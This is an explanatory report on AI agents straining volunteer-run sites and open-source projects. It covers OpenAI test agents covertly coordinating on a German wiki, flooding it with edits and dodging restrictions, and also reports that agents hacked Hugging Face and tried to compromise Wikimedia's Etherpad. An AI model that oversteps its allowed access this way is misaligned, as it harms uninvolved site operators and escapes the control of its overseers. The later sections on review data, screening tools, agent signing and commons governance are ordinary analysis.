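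The public learned of the incident on September 4, when researchers from the nonprofit Nightingale published their findings. By then OpenAI had known for weeks, according to Nolan's (2026) *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. A spokesperson said the activity was unrelated to a July breach in which OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and would not have belonged in a report on that breach (ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*). The company also said it had been transparent and had worked with outsiders in good faith.

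Sydney von Arx, one of the researchers, thought it extremely unlikely that OpenAI had wanted its agents to do this. That is a good reason not to accuse the company of deliberately attacking the wiki, but a much weaker one for leaving the clean-up to the moderator, who had no part in the test and no control over the agents.

### Why the counts differ

Published counts of the agents' edits range from about 13,400 to 18,000, mostly because they cover different sites and treat human edits differently. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* compares the figure Reuters reported with the researchers' own totals. De Marzo and colleagues used the data the researchers later released.

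| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About 18,000 | Posts on all the sites the researchers examined |
| About 17,000 | Suspected agent edits on DseWiki |
| More than 15,000 | The figure Reuters reported for DseWiki |
| 14,591 | Saved revisions in the public data, from four wikis, including some by people |
| 13,661 | The same data without three human accounts and edits that had no username |
| 13,372 | Revisions in the public data from the largest of the four wikis |

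KIberblick's figure of 13,400 posts is probably the last of these, rounded. The public data may contain fewer edits than the researchers' totals because the data include only revisions the wikis had stored. The 17,000 figure is the best estimate of what DseWiki's moderator faced, but outsiders can check the 13,661 figure.

None of these figures is a count of agents. The number of usernames is a closer guide, but an agent could use several names, and several agents sometimes used the same generic one.

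### Traces on other sites

The researchers first recognised the agents by their speed and usernames, then found network evidence. According to eSecurity Planet, 98.5% of the suspected edits on DseWiki came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Azure has many other customers, but the researchers also found related traffic from the service ChatGPT uses to fetch web pages, and visits from other addresses associated with OpenAI. OpenAI has since confirmed that the agents were its own.

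De Marzo and colleagues found only 256 different components, such as "Research", "Helper" and "Scout", in the usernames of the 1,201 accounts that wrote about the test questions. New arrivals mostly built their names from components they could see in recent usernames. Investigators can search other sites for repeated components like these.

Volunteer researchers soon found more sites, according to Axios. Reuters, in a report carried by Euronext, put the number at 10 or more after reviewing findings from six researchers and groups, three of which had not published theirs. Fortune (2026) reported 12. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Agenten* (2026) says the total had passed 20 by September 10, and attributes the differences to people counting in different ways while the search continued. The sites included several universities' link shorteners, public services for sharing text, and RubyGems, the package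 directory for the Ruby programming language.

Reuters said the behaviour on these sites was not hacking and was in some ways "closer to spam". OpenAI did not say how many sites its agents had used, but said it had so far found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face breach. That may well be true, but severity depends partly on who has to deal with the result. A few thousand messages, trivial to a company that runs many agents, can take up one person's spare time for weeks.

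Cleaning up can also destroy the evidence. If DseWiki's operator had erased the agents' pages and logs, nobody could have shown how many edits there were or where they came from. De Marzo and colleagues note that the record exists only because the researchers and the operator chose to keep it. A volunteer who deletes what looks like ordinary spam has no particular reason to keep a record.

### What the Wikimedia Foundation found

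On October 5, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that OpenAI's agents had made unapproved edits. Almost all of the edits were tests, and none were on pages that general readers see. They were the smallest part of the report, which also described failed attempts to compromise Etherpad, a note-taking tool the Foundation hosts for volunteers. Other agents, which the Foundation thought were also probably OpenAI's, used Etherpad to take notes about their tasks.

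According to Bot Mutiny, the Foundation found no evidence that agents had coordinated through its systems, as they had on DseWiki, or that anyone had compromised its systems or data. Its findings therefore don't suggest that the agents made Wikipedia's articles less accurate.

The agents generated far more traffic than edits. The Foundation attributed millions of automated requests to them. They also crawled millions of pages, mainly on Wikidata, a database of facts that anyone can edit, and Wikimedia Commons, a collection of images and other media. They sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which researchers and developers use to search the database. The Foundation said this "may have contributed" to a partial outage of the service in May. During the outage, half of external queries timed out and six servers supplied data more than 20 hours old, according to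 Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026).

It is hard to say how much the agents contributed without knowing when their queries arrived. Spread evenly over a month, 300,000 queries would average about seven a minute, which a large service could probably handle, but the same number within an hour would average 83 a second. Some queries also take far more work to answer than others.

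The cause of such a failure can be hard to find. Wikimedia's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), a set of engineers' notes, describes delays that affected the query service in one of its data centres on May 7. The engineers first blamed a group of scrapers (programs that collect data in bulk) and limited their traffic. Fewer queries then timed out, but the data kept falling further behind, so heavy traffic did not seem to be the whole problem. This may not be the outage the Foundation meant, because the incident report for that one is dated May 13.

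OpenAI's agents were also only part of a larger load from bots. Wikimedia slides from 2025 attributed 35% of page views but 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic to bots. Most human readers want the same popular articles, which the servers can keep ready. Bots also request millions of obscure ones, which take more work to retrieve. The slides describe "constant disruption and high workload" for the teams that run the servers.

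The Foundation put considerable effort into tracing the agents, and Greig reports that it is concerned many other websites lack the staff or money for such an investigation. The Foundation wants AI companies to make their agents easy to identify. For now, it said, the burden "is falling onto everyone else, including smaller organizations."

### How many pull requests agents send, and how many get in

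Agents' work is easiest to measure in open-source software, where many coding agents label their pull requests. AIDev, a dataset first described in 2025, contains 932,791 pull requests by agents on GitHub, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). Many of these are presumably in people's own projects, where the owner asked for the work. Researchers therefore mostly use a smaller set of 33,596 pull requests to 2,807 projects that at least 100 GitHub users have starred (bookmarked).

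That is an average of only 12 per project, but AIDev leaves out any work that couldn't be identified as an agent's from the account name, a label or information attached to the code. OpenAI's Codex made 65% of the pull requests in the smaller set, so any overall average mostly reflects how projects treated Codex.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that maintainers of projects with at least 500 stars had merged 6,774 of 11,048 closed pull requests by AI agents, or 61%. Maintainers had rejected 46% of the 3,225 bug fixes in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), which covers four agents but not Codex.

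An agent's measured acceptance rate can depend heavily on which pull requests a study counts. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) gives acceptance rates of 83% for Codex and 45% for GitHub's Copilot. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) used the same dataset but gives Copilot a rate of 68%, because it counted only closed pull requests that someone other than their creator had reviewed or commented on. This excludes work that maintainers ignored or had not yet decided on, so the rate better reflects how pull requests fare after review but is a worse measure of how an agent's submissions fare overall.

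The count of rejections has the same problem. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) excludes pull requests that are still open, as earlier research did. So a pull request that has gone unanswered for months doesn't count as a rejection, although unanswered work is the clearest sign that reviewers can't keep up.

Agents' contributions can have a high acceptance rate and still need further work. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 567 pull requests that people had made with Anthropic's Claude Code. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, but only 54.9% of those went in without further changes, so about 46% of all the submissions were accepted as they were. Later work by Watanabe and colleagues, cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), found that maintainers merged Claude Code pull requests less often than human ones from the same authors in the same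 projects. This is a fairer comparison than one between different people, because a trusted developer's work may be accepted easily whichever tool they use.

An agent that arrives uninvited will probably succeed less often than these averages suggest. Copilot usually starts work after a maintainer assigns it a task, so the project already wants the change. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that the more experience a project had with an agent, the more likely it was to accept the agent's attempts to make software run faster.

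| The project's earlier experience of the agent | Performance fixes accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Had seen its pull requests but merged none | 31% |
| Had merged 1 to 4 | 51% |
| Had merged 5 to 19 | 58% |
| Had merged 20 or more | 70% |

Experience may not cause all of this increase. Maintainers who dislike an agent's work soon stop using it, so the projects in the last row are the ones where it was already doing well. Maintainers may also learn which tasks suit the agent and how to describe them. Either way, 37% is probably a better guide than 61% to how a project will receive an unfamiliar agent, although these figures cover only one kind of change.

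Agents' pull requests can fail for reasons other than bad code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* summarises a study in which Ehsani and colleagues annotated rejected pull requests by hand. Most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or they did not build or pass tests. Maintainers were also less likely to merge larger changes. When a reviewer abandons a pull request, the code may be bad, or it may be fine and the reviewer may have run out of time. Two agents that pick up the same issue can both solve it, but the project needs only one solution.

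Much of AIDev's data dates from 2025, and coding agents have improved considerably since then, so the acceptance rates probably understate how often current agents' code works. Better agents won't necessarily shorten the review queue, though, because they also give people more reason to submit the agents' work.

### Bad contributions and good ones that still need review

Better AI reduces the harm from bad contributions more reliably than it reduces the time needed to review good ones. At curl, the file-transfer project, reviewing good security reports was taking hours each day, even after most of the junk reports had stopped.

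Suppose a project's volunteers have 500 hours a year for review and each contribution takes half an hour, so they can review 1,000 a year. They accept all the good contributions they review and 5% of the bad ones. One year the project receives 1,000 contributions, of which 40% are good. The next year agents are twice as reliable and 80% of contributions are good, but the project receives 3,000. In both years, 150 contributions come from human newcomers, and the volunteers choose at random what to review.

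| | 1,000 contributions, 40% good | 3,000 contributions, 80% good |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Good ones accepted after review | 400 | 800 |
| Not reviewed | 0 | 2,000 |
| Bad ones in the program, if it is a software project | 30 | 10 |
| Bad ones visible to readers, if it is a wiki | 30 | 410 |
| Human newcomers whose work gets a review | 150 | 50 |

The software project gets twice as many good changes and a third as many bad ones, because it reviews every change before accepting it. The wiki publishes entries before reviewing them, so it also has 2,000 unchecked entries, 400 of which are bad. Its readers gain 2,000 good entries, but the share of visible entries that are bad rises from about 7% to 15%, even though the agents are more reliable.

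The software project may lose future reviewers too, because two-thirds of its human newcomers hear nothing back. Its maintainers could avoid this by reviewing people's work first, but they would need to know which contributions came from people. They could also spend more hours on review, but they would then have less time for other work, such as fixing bugs that nobody has submitted a patch for.

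## Measures meant to work at scale

Volunteer projects can seldom recruit reviewers as fast as agents can produce work, so most remedies are meant to reduce how much people have to read. Software can reject some contributions before anyone reads them, projects can restrict who submits them, and AI companies can make their agents recognisable so that sites can block them. xAI went further with its encyclopedia, Grokipedia, and had an AI review contributions. All of these measures place a burden on someone, often someone other than the person who sent the contribution.

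### Automated screening

ClueBot NG, the bot that reverts vandalism on English Wikipedia, has the longest useful record. It scores each new edit and reverts those that score above a threshold. Its operators set the threshold based on what share of good edits they were willing to revert by mistake. According to the bot's documentation, it catches about 40% of vandalism if it is allowed to wrongly revert one good edit in 1,000, and about 55% if it is allowed one in 400.

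If 7% of 10,000 edits are vandalism, the stricter setting removes 280 of the 700 bad edits and about nine good ones, leaving 420 bad edits for people to find. The looser setting removes 385 bad edits and about 23 good ones, leaving 315 for people to find.

In the first half of 2011, ClueBot NG went offline four times, for days or weeks each time. Geiger and Halfaker used these outages as natural experiments in *When the Levee Breaks* (2013). Without the bot, bad edits took almost twice as long to be reverted. Fewer were reverted during the outages, but people and other tools eventually caught up. The bot's main contribution was therefore speed. Wikipedia's quality control did not collapse without it, but readers saw more vandalism and volunteers had more work.

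Automated screening also had a drawback that took years to notice. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013), Halfaker and colleagues examined why the number of active Wikipedia editors had been falling since 2007. They found that Wikipedia had become more likely to reject the early work of well-meaning newcomers, though newcomers had not become noticeably worse. Those whose work was rejected were less likely to stay. They named the software used to reject edits as one of the main causes. That software included programs that let a person revert an edit with a click, so the study doesn't show that ClueBot NG alone drove people away. Other changes, such as having fewer obvious articles left to write, may also have contributed.

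ClueBot NG is designed to detect vandalism, so it is unlikely to flag a polished paragraph whose source doesn't support it. The Wikimedia Foundation has since built Automoderator, a similar tool with much the same limitation, for other language editions. Each community can choose how cautious its settings are.

In software projects, automatic rejection of AI slop is still fairly rare. Raskin and colleagues found that bots closed 5.9% of the closed pull requests in their sample. Most of these bots were simple scripts rather than AI reviewers. The most common reason, given in 79 cases, was that the contributor had not followed the project's guidelines, for example by leaving out part of the required description. In another 54 cases, the only reason given was that the work looked AI-generated. The sample covers only pull requests that somebody labelled or renamed as slop, so it misses bots that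 close bad work without marking it as slop.

A script that checks for a missing description takes almost no resources to run, but an agent can easily supply the description. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, suggest a more demanding check for bug fixes. The contributor supplies a test, and the project's software runs it on the old code, where it should fail, and then on the new code, where it should pass. A test that passes on both doesn't show that the fix did anything. This check is useful whoever wrote the change, so nobody has to guess whether an agent did.

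Many projects already use AI reviewers, which can look for problems that such tests miss. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Duma and colleagues in which many AI-made pull requests received no review, and automated agents did much of the reviewing on the rest. People often directed the agent that had written the code rather than reviewing the code independently.

Using one AI to check another is risky if both make the same mistakes. Suppose 10% of generated changes are faulty and a reviewer catches 80% of those. The faulty changes that get through are then 2% of the total. But if the reviewing model never notices half of the faults, because it shares the mistaken assumptions of the model that wrote the changes, and catches 80% of the rest, 6% get through. A maintainer who trusts the reviewer's approval may also look less closely.

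Maintainers are divided about AI reviewers. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) asked 229 open-source practitioners which defences they were likely to adopt. Of these, 48% were likely to use AI as a first filter and 39% were unlikely to, while 73% were likely to tighten their ordinary automatic tests. Part of this difference may be because someone has to pay for the AI reviewer and a maintainer still has to check its comments, which can take longer than reviewing a small change without it.

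Baltes and colleagues would therefore use AI mainly for tasks whose results people can check quickly, such as grouping duplicate reports. Such grouping could have helped the Linux kernel's security list, where different people ran the same AI tools and reported the same bugs. Linus Torvalds called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" in May 2026. A maintainer can confirm in a minute that five reports describe one bug, and a grouping mistake is easy to undo. Baltes and colleagues would let a tool close duplicates by itself only after the project had measured how often the tool was wrong.

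### Vouching for contributors and limiting submissions

Projects can also screen contributors before reviewing their work. In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released Vouch, which keeps a list of approved contributors in a plain text file. When someone opens a pull request, a script checks the list for their username and can close the request if it is missing. A maintainer can add a person by writing "vouch" in a comment, or block them by writing "denounce".

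Hashimoto left each project to set its own standards, writing, "I'm not the value police for the world" (quoted in Willison, 2026). One maintainer might vouch for someone who has explained a bug well, while another might insist on having met them. According to the documentation reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Vouch* (2026), accounts registered as bots skip the check, so a project has to control those separately. An agent using an ordinary account still needs a vouch.

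A new account starts without a vouch, so someone who loses an old account can't simply rejoin under another name. This partly solves the problem of easily replaced pseudonyms. A trusted person can still hand their account to an agent, but they now risk losing a vouched account.

Vouch also lets projects import one another's lists, which saves work but spreads mistakes. If a project trusts 20 other lists, and each has an independent 1% chance of vouching for a particular bad account, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. Importing denunciations can do more harm, because one maintainer's misjudgment could exclude an innocent newcomer from many projects whose maintainers have never dealt with that person.

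Nobody appears to have published measurements of how Vouch affects review time, the quality of contributions or the number of newcomers. Its documentation describes it as experimental. In Afroz and colleagues' survey, only 39% of practitioners said they were likely to require endorsement or verified identity, perhaps because doing so takes a lot of effort and keeps out strangers who might be good contributors.

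Robles and German (2026), in *Open Source Stewardship Communities*, describe what projects might lose if only approved people may submit code. A user with an unusual need could once write the missing feature and offer it to the maintainers. Under this restriction, that user has to persuade a maintainer to spend time on it. Maintainers also tend to know people like themselves, so a system of personal endorsement may make their successors less varied. Maintainers may not notice a shortage of successors for years, because their own agents let a small team keep producing code. These effects are argued for rather than measured, but they are reason enough not to judge the measure a success by a shorter queue alone.

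In February 2026 GitHub let projects disable pull requests or reserve them for collaborators (GitHub, 2026). In June it added a cap on how many pull requests an outsider can have open in a project at once. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. An AI agent's pull requests count towards its user's limit, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*.

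A cap of two open pull requests per person is meant to make contributors decide which two are worth reviewing. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project for building AI agents, told GitHub that the cap had "helped us want to review pull requests again". Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a program for installing software, also welcomed it, because enthusiastic users had been sending many nearly identical changes. These reports are encouraging, but GitHub chose them to promote its own feature and published no comparison of projects with and without it.

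Raskin and colleagues' data suggest that caps would do little about many slop pull requests. The 1,786 in their sample came from 1,074 accounts, at least half of which had sent only one. At click, a library for building command-line programs, 256 accounts had sent 291. Unless those accounts also had open pull requests that nobody labelled as slop, even a cap of one open pull request per account could have delayed at most 35 of the 291. A cap is better suited to a few prolific contributors than to hundreds of people who each ask an agent for one fix.

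Caps also limit only how many pull requests are open at once, so a contributor can send a new one whenever an old one is closed. The median unmerged pull request in the sample was closed within about six and a half hours. At that speed, an agent limited to three open pull requests could send about 11 a day to the same project. A maintainer who closes bad work quickly therefore gets less protection from the cap than one who leaves it open. GitHub was still exploring ways to catch people who send pull requests to hundreds of projects at once.

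Harsher restrictions affect more newcomers. After the February change, one developer complained that it would "gatekeep new members", according to Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026). Others replied that maintainers had always been free to refuse outsiders' work. In late June GitHub also let projects stop outsiders from opening issues, the reports people use to describe bugs or request features. A newcomer who can neither submit work nor open issues can't show that they deserve trust. GitHub acknowledges in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* that restrictions can disproportionately affect first-time contributors acting in good faith.

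One-time contributors were already doing worse before these settings existed. Afroz and colleagues used activity from 2023 and 2024 at 294 projects to predict what would have happened in 2025 if earlier patterns had continued. Maintainers merged one-time contributors' pull requests 18% less often than predicted, a fall from roughly 50% to 40%. They merged other contributors' pull requests about 3% less often than predicted. AI-written work is a plausible cause, but under this method any unexpected change in 2025 counts as an effect of AI, including a change in maintainers' patience. Some people may also have contributed only once because their first pull request was rejected and they gave up.

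A waiting period can be a gentler measure. In September 2017, English Wikipedia began a six-month trial that required accounts to be four days old and have ten edits before they could create articles. The Wikimedia Foundation's analysis found no clear loss of newcomers, but volunteers had more drafts to review. The editors later made the restriction permanent. The trial suggests that a short delay need not drive people away if they have another way to contribute. However, it took place before LLMs and gives no reason to expect that a four-day wait would deter an AI agent.

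### Making agents identify themselves

After finding OpenAI's unapproved agents on its sites, the Wikimedia Foundation asked AI companies to let non-profit website owners "easily identify, and choose how they interact with our services", Greig reports. A site that recognises an agent could let it read articles but not edit, slow down its requests, or direct it to a service built for heavy users. Sites can't reliably recognise agents now because programs identify themselves by name, and Petrillo and Müller point out in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that anyone can pretend to be "AIbot". A site that blocks that name may block an honest company because of an impostor's requests.

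Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, replaces the name with a cryptographic signature. An operator creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The agent uses the secret key to sign parts of each request, including the site's address and the signature's expiry time. The site uses the public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed the request and that nobody has altered the signed parts. An impostor can copy the agent's name but can't produce a new valid signature without the secret key.

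A signature identifies only the agents that sign. Suppose 1,000 visitors to a wiki include 100 agents, 60 of which sign. The site can recognise those 60, which leaves 900 people and 40 agents without signatures. An unsigned visitor is less likely to be an agent than the average visitor (about 4% compared with 10%), but those 40 probably include the agents the site would most like to find. If the site turned away everyone without a signature, it would exclude all 900 people.

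Even a valid signature proves only who holds the key. When an agent runs on a company's service, the signature may identify the company but not the customer who gave the instructions. It also doesn't show whether the agent's edits are accurate. Wikipedia's volunteers see page histories rather than the requests that reach the servers, so signatures wouldn't help them much unless the site displayed the result of the signature check beside each edit.

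An AI company can sign its agents' requests with little effort, but each website needs software to check the signatures, which is easier for a large site to manage than for a wiki with one moderator. If sites block every agent that identifies itself, operators who want access will prefer not to sign, just as contributors avoid disclosing AI use when disclosure invites suspicion. Offering signed agents faster read access would give operators a reason to sign without letting the agents edit.

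OpenAI began signing the traffic of its ChatGPT agent in 2025. But the agents on the programming wiki DseWiki came from an internal test, and researchers still had to trace them by other means. A company can sign one product's traffic and overlook another's. Petrillo and Müller say that large companies don't always know how much data their teams are taking from Wikimedia.

If OpenAI disclosed incidents itself, it could alert sites that had not noticed anything. After an incident, it can search its own logs for every site its agents contacted, while outsiders must search one site at a time. OpenAI confirmed the DseWiki incident only after Reuters reported it. Fortune says unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The company then said that such incidents called for more transparency, according to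 Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

Prompt disclosure would embarrass OpenAI somewhat and perhaps expose it to legal trouble, but with it DseWiki's moderator could have known whom to contact while the agents were still posting. It would not help with an agent that someone runs at home on a downloaded model, because there may be no company with a record of what that agent did.

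### Handing the review to an AI

Grokipedia is the clearest test of letting an AI decide which edits to accept. Readers suggest corrections to its AI-written articles through a form, and an LLM approves or rejects each one. In the first few months, the median decision took about three minutes, far faster than volunteers could manage at that scale.

Grokipedia stopped reviewing suggested edits around April 24, 2026, without announcing it. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, discovered this after noticing that suggestions had been waiting for more than six weeks. They submitted an easy one, that SpaceX had listed its shares on the stock market. It joined other pending suggestions of the same fact, some submitted the day after the listing.

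They then checked 34,519 pages with about 225,000 suggested edits and found no decisions from the previous three months. More than 13,000 suggestions were still pending. To see whether the articles were changing in some other way, they compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24. None of the articles' text had changed.

Bad suggestions don't seem to have overwhelmed the system. About 97% of submissions were labelled as factual updates, and the system had approved 76.5% of those before the halt. In August, DiResta and Robertson did not know whether xAI was preparing a major revision or had abandoned the project.

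Its record of past decisions was also unreliable. After an apparent mass rewrite in March, the system could no longer find the passages that many old suggestions referred to, and relabelled accepted edits as rejected. Of ten accepted changes to the article on the actress Prunella Scales, nine later appeared as rejected, although their content seemed to be in the article. Someone judging the AI's decisions from the log would therefore have reached the wrong conclusion.

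The halt doesn't show how well Grokipedia's AI reviewed edits, and nor do its earlier speed and approval rate, which don't measure how many approvals were correct. When ClueBot NG broke down, Wikipedia's volunteers could still see the unreverted edits and deal with them, if more slowly, whereas Grokipedia's readers could only add to the queue once its reviewer stopped.

Contributors lost time because of this. Thirteen people had made almost 43% of all human suggestions, and the most prolific had submitted more than 8,000. People with mistakes in their biographies may have been harmed more, since they had no working way to correct the mistakes. These mistakes can also spread, because chatbots cite Grokipedia.

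Jimmy Wales's position is that AI agents may alert Wikipedia's editors to news but should not edit, which leaves the final decision to people. If an agent reports that a small town has elected a new mayor, an editor can look for a reliable source and make the change. If the agent is wrong or stops working, the article stays as it was. Editors still have to check each alert, so many poor alerts would just create another queue. But an alert service is much safer to test than agents that edit, because editors can switch it off without having to repair any articles.

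Projects that require human review will miss some useful changes that an AI could have made overnight, and this loss may grow as models improve. A reasonable next step would be to let an AI act alone on one narrow task where people can measure and reverse its mistakes, as Wikipedia's bot approval process already allows. Grokipedia gave one system authority over every subject and left its users no way to take over.

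### Ostrom's conditions for a lasting commons

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities managed shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems without exhausting them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight conditions common among the arrangements that lasted. They include clear boundaries, rules suited to local circumstances, and ways for the people affected by the rules to help change them. Baltes and colleagues apply these conditions to software projects, where the resource at risk is reviewers' time, since articles and programs aren't used up when people copy them.

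Three of Ostrom's conditions are especially hard for automatic measures to meet. The people who monitor a commons should be its users or answer to them. Penalties should start small and grow if someone keeps breaking the rules. Disputes should be quick and easy to settle.

| Measure | Who can check how it is working | Can penalties start small? | What a wrongly affected person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
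| ClueBot NG | Any editor, from public page histories | Yes, it can undo one edit | Restore the edit and report the mistake |
| Vouch | Anyone who can read the project's list | Partly, since a project can merely withhold a vouch | Ask a maintainer, if they can still reach one |
| GitHub's cap on pull requests | The project's maintainers | Yes | Ask for an exemption |
| Signed requests | The site's owner | Yes, a site can slow an agent before blocking it | Contact the owner |
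| Grokipedia's AI review | Outsiders only in part, from an unreliable log | Not really, since it judges suggestions one at a time | Nothing effective during the halt |

Monitoring works best when it is part of something people already want to do. In the irrigation systems around Valencia that Ostrom described, a farmer waiting for water had good reason to watch the farmer whose turn came first. Wikipedia's watchlists work similarly. An automatic screen preserves this monitoring only if people can see what it rejects. A filter that deleted submissions before anyone saw them would save more time, but nobody would find out how many good newcomers it had turned away.

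Graduated penalties suit people who want to keep contributing. Baltes and colleagues would first return an incomplete contribution with a request for the missing evidence, and limit a person's submissions only after repeated violations. This is sensible for a student who forgot to run a test, but can be wasteful for an unattended agent, which may send an equally poor replacement a minute later. A cap on open submissions is a useful first penalty for such an agent because it limits the number of replacements even if nobody reads the explanation.

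Dispute resolution that takes little effort or money is harder to preserve. Valencia's water court hears farmers' complaints in public each Thursday, and the farmers have to give up their own time to attend. An agent can dispute every decision with almost no effort or expense for its operator, so a process that is easy for both sides could be the next thing to overwhelm volunteers. This has not happened much yet in software projects. Contributors protested in only 4.1% of the cases Raskin and colleagues examined. But maintainers gave no reason in 439 cases, which leaves an honest contributor with little to dispute.

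Small requests can keep appeals easy for people without inviting endless argument. The bot at refined-github, a browser extension, closes suspected AI work but tells contributors who are human and have tested their changes to include a screenshot or video. Electron, a toolkit for desktop programs, invites people to resubmit if its bot was wrong. An agent might be able to do either, but the maintainer would then have something concrete to examine. A project that rejects work automatically should probably also have a person check a random sample of the rejections, since many newcomers won't complain.

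Ostrom's communities could usually penalise the people who were using up the shared resource. Wikipedia's volunteers can block an account, but they have no authority over the company whose agents created it. Kitson reports that Wales told AFP Wikipedia was starting to block AI companies that were not "behaving themselves" and had signed agreements with several large technology firms. He wants AI companies to pay their share of server costs. Wikipedia can bargain with these companies because their chatbots rely on its articles, whereas DseWiki's moderator had nothing comparable to withhold.
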